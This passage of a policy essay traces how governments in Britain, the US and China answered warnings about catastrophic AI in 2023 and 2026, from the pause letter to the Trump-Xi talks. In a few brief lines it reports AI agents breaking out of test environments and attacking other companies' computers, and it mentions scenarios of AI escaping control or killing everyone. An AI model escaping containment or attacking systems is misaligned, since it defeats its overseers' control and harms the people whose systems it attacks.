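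Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a government wants it for. Existing models and narrower systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide much of the medicine and economic growth people hope for. A government that wants dominance can't get it from a weaker system, but one that mainly fears being dominated may already have a substitute in its nuclear weapons, as Nixon did, as long as superintelligence could not disable them.

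Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests, but easier than limits on biological weapons. A large data center is much easier to find than a fermenter, but inspectors would still have to work out what its chips are doing, and better algorithms may eventually let developers use fewer chips. Korzekwa adds that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Catching nine violations out of ten would therefore work very well for CFCs but might fail completely for superintelligence.

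The two Cold War precedents give conflicting evidence about whether a rival will cooperate. Khrushchev accepted a partial nuclear test ban after nine years of argument and kept it, but Brezhnev's government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it on a huge scale. Soviet leaders had similar reasons to distrust Washington in both cases. The main difference is that in 1963 they knew they would be caught if they cheated. This is a reason to worry more about whether compliance with an AI agreement could be inspected than about whether Beijing is sincere.

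Countries' relative positions also matter, because a ban tends to favor the country that is ahead by preserving its lead. In 1963 China regarded the nuclear test ban as a scheme to keep it from getting the bomb. It might see an American proposal to halt AI in much the same way while the United States has the best models and most of the chips. In 1987 the CFC negotiators dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting the Soviet Union finish factories already under construction and giving poorer countries ten extra years. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Comparable terms for AI might include access to chips or to the benefits of existing models. An American government that regards its lead as protection would find these much harder to offer than concessions on refrigerants.

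## What governments did after the AI warnings of 2023 and 2026

Governments heard that AI would let them dominate every rival, which nobody had told them about refrigerants. They also heard warnings of catastrophe, and both messages were loudest in the spring of 2023 and again in 2026. If the critics are right that such warnings push states to race, governments should have responded with new spending and new controls aimed at a rival, or with new rules and talks if warnings can restrain them. In 2023 they did some of both.

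### The pause letter and its first effects

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The letter warned of losing control of civilization and complained of a race among laboratories. Neither the letter nor the extinction statement published two months later named a rival country or promised anyone an advantage.

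No laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, announced a new AI company in July 2023. That same month, the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to promise that outsiders could test their models before release. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

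It is hard to tell how much the warnings caused this, because officials were using ChatGPT that spring and could have been alarmed by it without reading an open letter. Britain offers better evidence because its government changed its plans partway through the year.

### Britain's taskforce

On April 24, 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers presented it mainly as a way to build "sovereign" British capabilities and keep the country competitive. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead it. Two months earlier, he had written in the Financial Times that "we must slow down the race to God-like AI." By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

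So a project that began with national competitiveness became a safety project after the warnings, the reverse of what the critics would predict. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, explained why in a speech that October. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it yet. He decided to study the danger and said Britain would not "rush to regulate," since nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

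In November 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," but it didn't commit any of them to slow down.

Britain's budget of March 2023 also promised about £900 million for a very large supercomputer and AI research, but that was a week before the pause letter. In November the government tripled the part meant for AI research, to £300 million. In August 2024 a new government shelved the supercomputer, saying there was no money for it, which a government that believed it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to do. It revived the project the following year. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed more of its work toward crime and national security.

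### Biden's order and the controls on China

President Biden signed his order on AI on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time, to tell the government and share its safety test results, but it did not require anyone to stop training.

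Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had been influenced by seeing fake AI images of himself and hearing how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, which Reed said gave him plenty more to worry about. In the film, an AI escapes human control and the world's governments compete to get hold of it. Those governments behave as the critics describe, but Biden came away wanting safety tests. Reed was promoting a new policy, so he is not the best source on Biden's thinking, but there are few others.

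In the same months, American officials also imposed controls that they justified by rivalry with China. In August 2023 Biden restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. On October 17, less than two weeks before the safety order, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said advanced chips could lead to AI breakthroughs important to China's military.

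The history of the rule doesn't fit the critics' argument, although the timing does. The department had imposed the main controls a year earlier, before the pause letter and ChatGPT. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and the new rule covered those. Officials would have had the same reason to write it without any warnings about extinction.

Biden also agreed with Xi Jinping in November 2023 to hold government talks on the dangers of AI. The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round before Biden left office.

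The Senate came closest to answering the first wave of warnings with a call for more spending. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine private forums on AI in late 2023. On December 6, senators attended one on "doomsday scenarios" and another on national security. The following May, Schumer and three colleagues recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on nonmilitary AI research. A senator could well have left the doomsday forum impressed by AI's power and the security forum afraid of China. But the National Security Commission on AI had already proposed the $32 billion figure in 2021, and Congress never provided the money.

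### The revocation and the vice president's answer

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." Trump repealed it on his first day in office, and three days later he signed an order making "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy. China was a reason to seek dominance, but Republicans had enough reason to oppose Biden's order without it. Their stated objections were mostly about business and domestic politics.

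In February 2025, JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety." Three months later, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him about *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario describes the United States and China racing to superintelligence, and in one of its two endings the AI kills everyone. Vance said he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

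Few officials have answered the question so directly. Vance had read a warning that included the power claim, the danger claim and the rivalry claim, and he didn't call the danger imaginary. Like Truman in 1950, he gave the rival as the reason for not stopping. But his Paris speech came two months before *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario can't have made him oppose safety rules, though it may have made him think there was more to lose.

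By then this reasoning was common in Washington. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) predicted that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, "America's economic and military dominance will evaporate," and described Trump's response to China as similar to Biden's. The Trump administration was already familiar with the idea of a race before the warnings of 2026.

### Claude Mythos and the fear of hacking

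The second wave of warnings began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Unlike the signatories of 2023, who had warned about systems that didn't exist yet, Anthropic was warning about a model it had already built. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

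If warnings about AI create an attention hazard for states, the Mythos announcement should have created one, because any intelligence agency could infer from it that an AI company had a tool worth copying or stealing. No government is known to have announced a program to match Mythos, but one that wanted a hacking tool would be unlikely to say so. Agencies had also been interested in automated hacking for years. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards, which left little time for anyone to respond to the restriction itself.

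There is also no clear case of a government imposing new limits because of Mythos. In August 2026 the European Union gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models, but its legislators had set that date two years earlier.

American officials did connect hacking with rivalry. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Critics expect this argument, in which a danger becomes a reason to stay ahead. But the danger he cited was AI in Chinese hands, which he could have learned about from the attacks rather than from warnings about AI's power.

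### Two weeks in September

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced he was leaving the company. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Three days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that he strongly expected progress to continue until AI could improve itself, and that he feared nobody was ready for the consequences.

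On September 10, a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction. Trump said he wasn't worried at all. He said his real concern was failing to win the AI race, according to a CNBC report that the Chinese Press website carried in translation. He put the American lead over China at about a year, which he called large.

Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down two days later, and Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. On September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen." He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a news report from Dublin, adds that he accepted the need for some regulation but didn't say what kind, and that he thought winning would help deal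 with the risks.

Amodei had wanted to use the American lead to slow down, but Trump said a slowdown would waste it. If Trump's remark about winning was more than a way to end the conversation, then besides ignoring the danger, he had a rough version of Aschenbrenner's argument that the leading country is the one that can make AI safe.

Trump kept to this position. Hagstrom (2026) reports in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that he said AI would do "more good than bad." On September 21 he said robots would not be attacking people any time soon. Raw Story interpreted this as a vow to accelerate in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

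Trump comes closer than any other leader to the official the critics imagine, because he heard the warning, believed in AI's power and dismissed the danger. But the September record doesn't show that he changed course. His order of January 2025 had already made dominance the goal, and he defended that goal in his replies to people who wanted him to give it up. To show that the warnings pushed him to race, someone would have to identify a budget, order or contract that he approved because of them.

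Trump also refused partly because it was AI companies that were asking. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* reports that David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House council on science and technology, told Amodei and the others on social media that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. This was a fair point and a reason to doubt the companies' warnings. But Coxon had given up his job, and Trump dismissed the danger two days later, so distrust of executives can't be the whole explanation.

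Sacks's challenge is also hard to reconcile with a belief that the United States must reach superintelligence first to survive. An adviser who believed that would not invite American companies to stop, even as a taunt.

Other Republicans didn't dismiss the danger. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away." In the same remarks he said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security, and he asked people not to panic. Johnson said he would bring the industry's leaders together. Biden had done more than that in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

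### Whether China could overtake

In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, published in Fortune the week of the Washington summit, Hyams (2026) accuses the administration of using the race as an excuse. He points out that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and make much of their progress by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger models are American, slowing American development would also slow China's.

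Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. His point about distillation is nevertheless one of the better arguments for slowing down even if others don't, because if he is right, the follower's speed depends on the leader's. The argument would hold for a year or two but not forever, since a company that copies for long enough also learns, and China is building its own chips.

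The administration's statements support him in part. Trump claimed a comfortable lead, and Bessent told CNBC in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, so neither was describing a rival about to win. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: once an administration treats technological primacy as national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous, however far ahead it is.

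### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed two bills to limit AI in 2026. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said they would introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would create a framework for regulating how companies deploy advanced models. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt the development of advanced AI until the federal government makes safety rules.

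Obernolte and Trahan announced their bill well before Coxon resigned or Amodei wrote his essay, so neither event prompted it, although both made it more topical. Trahan wrote on September 9 that safety researchers were quitting and powerful models were breaking out of the laboratories' control while companies raced ahead, and that Congress should stop standing by. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted "decisive action" to slow development and complained that Republican leaders had let members go home for the rest of the month. Neither he nor Johnson offered specifics.

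Garekar described Congress in mid-September as divided and inactive, and thought serious legislation or international cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Voters had other worries about AI, including electricity bills and the farmland and water that data centers use. Politicians from both parties were distancing themselves from data centers, while Trump still supported them. If AI development in the United States slows, local opposition to data centers may be as much a cause as fear of extinction.

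### The dialogue on "super intelligence"

Xi Jinping visited the White House from September 23 to 25, less than two weeks after Trump had rejected a slowdown. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

The White House calls the AI dialogue between the U.S. and China the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't imply a focus on superhuman systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese state news agency's account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), doesn't use it. Otherwise,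 the two governments' descriptions of what they agreed are nearly identical.

Neither the United States nor China has defined an incident or said what it would have to tell the other through the channel, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. An AI that escaped from a Chinese company and attacked nobody might not qualify.

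The administration was anxious not to appear to accept limits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control." Kratsios was defending American sovereignty, and he would probably have objected in similar terms to a world authority over matters other than AI. Trump gave a reason more directly related to racing when he said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

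Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said in New York on November 10 that it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." A misunderstanding between governments and a machine that nobody can control are different dangers, but testing models could help with either. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

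He had told an audience in June that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead. By November he was still saying that, but he was also negotiating with China about shared risks. A government can evidently hold both views at once, as Biden's did in October 2023.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Trump said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI. He said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without one.

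These statements differ a good deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Date in 2026 | What was agreed or said | Where it appears | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 25–26 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Statements by both governments | Meetings and a means of contact; no definition of an incident |
| November 10 | Exchanges on testing models | A speech by Bessent | Nothing yet; he said he expected it |
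| November 20 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Nothing specified |
| November 20 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | No rule or inspection that either side has described |

Only the September agreement appears in matching official texts, and it is not a treaty. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes a passage from the Chinese account of the meeting that calls for keeping AI "always under human control" but doesn't mention guardrails.

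The military understanding had a precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement. Bessent's version covers many more weapons but is less well documented. Either country would also give up very little by accepting it, since no general wants a machine to start a war on its own. The harder case is when AI picks the targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve them.

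Even so, Trump's language had changed. In September he didn't want guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead, but in November he welcomed joint ones. This may be because limits on Americans alone would help China, while joint limits would leave the lead unchanged. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a government that fears both the danger and its rival would likewise refuse to stop alone but be willing to stop together. This reading of Trump's remarks relies heavily on a few words at a press conference, and he could just have been describing a pleasant meeting.

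The warnings may not have done much to bring about the talks, either. The September summit also produced tariff cuts, a Chinese promise to buy at least ten million tons of American coal and two pandas for an American zoo. Two governments settling disputes on that scale might have added AI to the list anyway, as Biden and Xi had in 2023. Sears's theory would support a stronger claim, that better relations between the great powers made it possible for them to discuss a danger to everyone. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the two countries' competition over technology remained unresolved. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

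### What Beijing did with the warnings

Chinese officials did not dismiss the September warnings. That month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control over the technology. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control.

Chen's argument is national securitization, because he wanted to protect the party. He used it to ask for tighter rules at home, although the critics say this framing leads to racing. A government that fears its own citizens may have more reason to worry about uncontrolled AI than one that mainly fears a foreign army.

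In mid-November, a few days before the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on frontier AI. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

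The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to claim that only Western companies and philosophers talk about extinction. It is weaker evidence about policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Because it was published days before a summit, it could also be meant to show foreigners that Beijing is the responsible party. But Chinese officials read *Qiushi* to learn what they are supposed to think, and an official who wants to argue for limits on AI can now quote the essay.

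Chinese companies are discussing the self-improving AI that the essay warns about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they expect a very useful technology and don't expect it to escape or conquer anyone, so they don't yet accept the claim about AI's power in its strongest form or the claim about its danger. They are going faster for ordinary commercial reasons.

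Beijing also publicly describes its talks with the US as a way to help AI advance, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### The same warnings in different capitals

Governments responded differently to similar warnings. Sunak set up a laboratory to study the danger. Biden required reports from companies and restricted China's access to chips. Trump revoked the reporting requirement, dismissed the risk of extinction, and then agreed to talk to Xi. Xi's security minister asked for more control. Each response resembled what that government already wanted. Biden's officials were inclined to regulate and had begun restricting chips before the first wave of warnings, Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, and the Chinese state has long wanted control over information technology.

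The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the differences. In 2023 the warnings rested mostly on argument. By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' computers, and the head of a leading laboratory was asking for a slowdown. Yet Washington adopted more safety rules after the 2023 warnings than in the weeks after the 2026 ones, because the change of president mattered more than the additional evidence.

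The governments' responses fit best with the idea that officials use a warning to support what they had already planned. They count against the view that warnings cause races, and nearly as much against the hope that better warnings will stop them. Britain and the United States are partial exceptions. Britain's taskforce changed its purpose within months, under a government that had been more interested in building an AI industry than in inspecting it. Trump went from talking about "negative forces" to talking about "joint guardrails" in ten weeks. Both changes were toward caution, though only the British one has so far produced an institution.

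The two presidents may soon have a chance to say what the guardrails are. They expect to hold their fourth meeting in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to try to govern AI.
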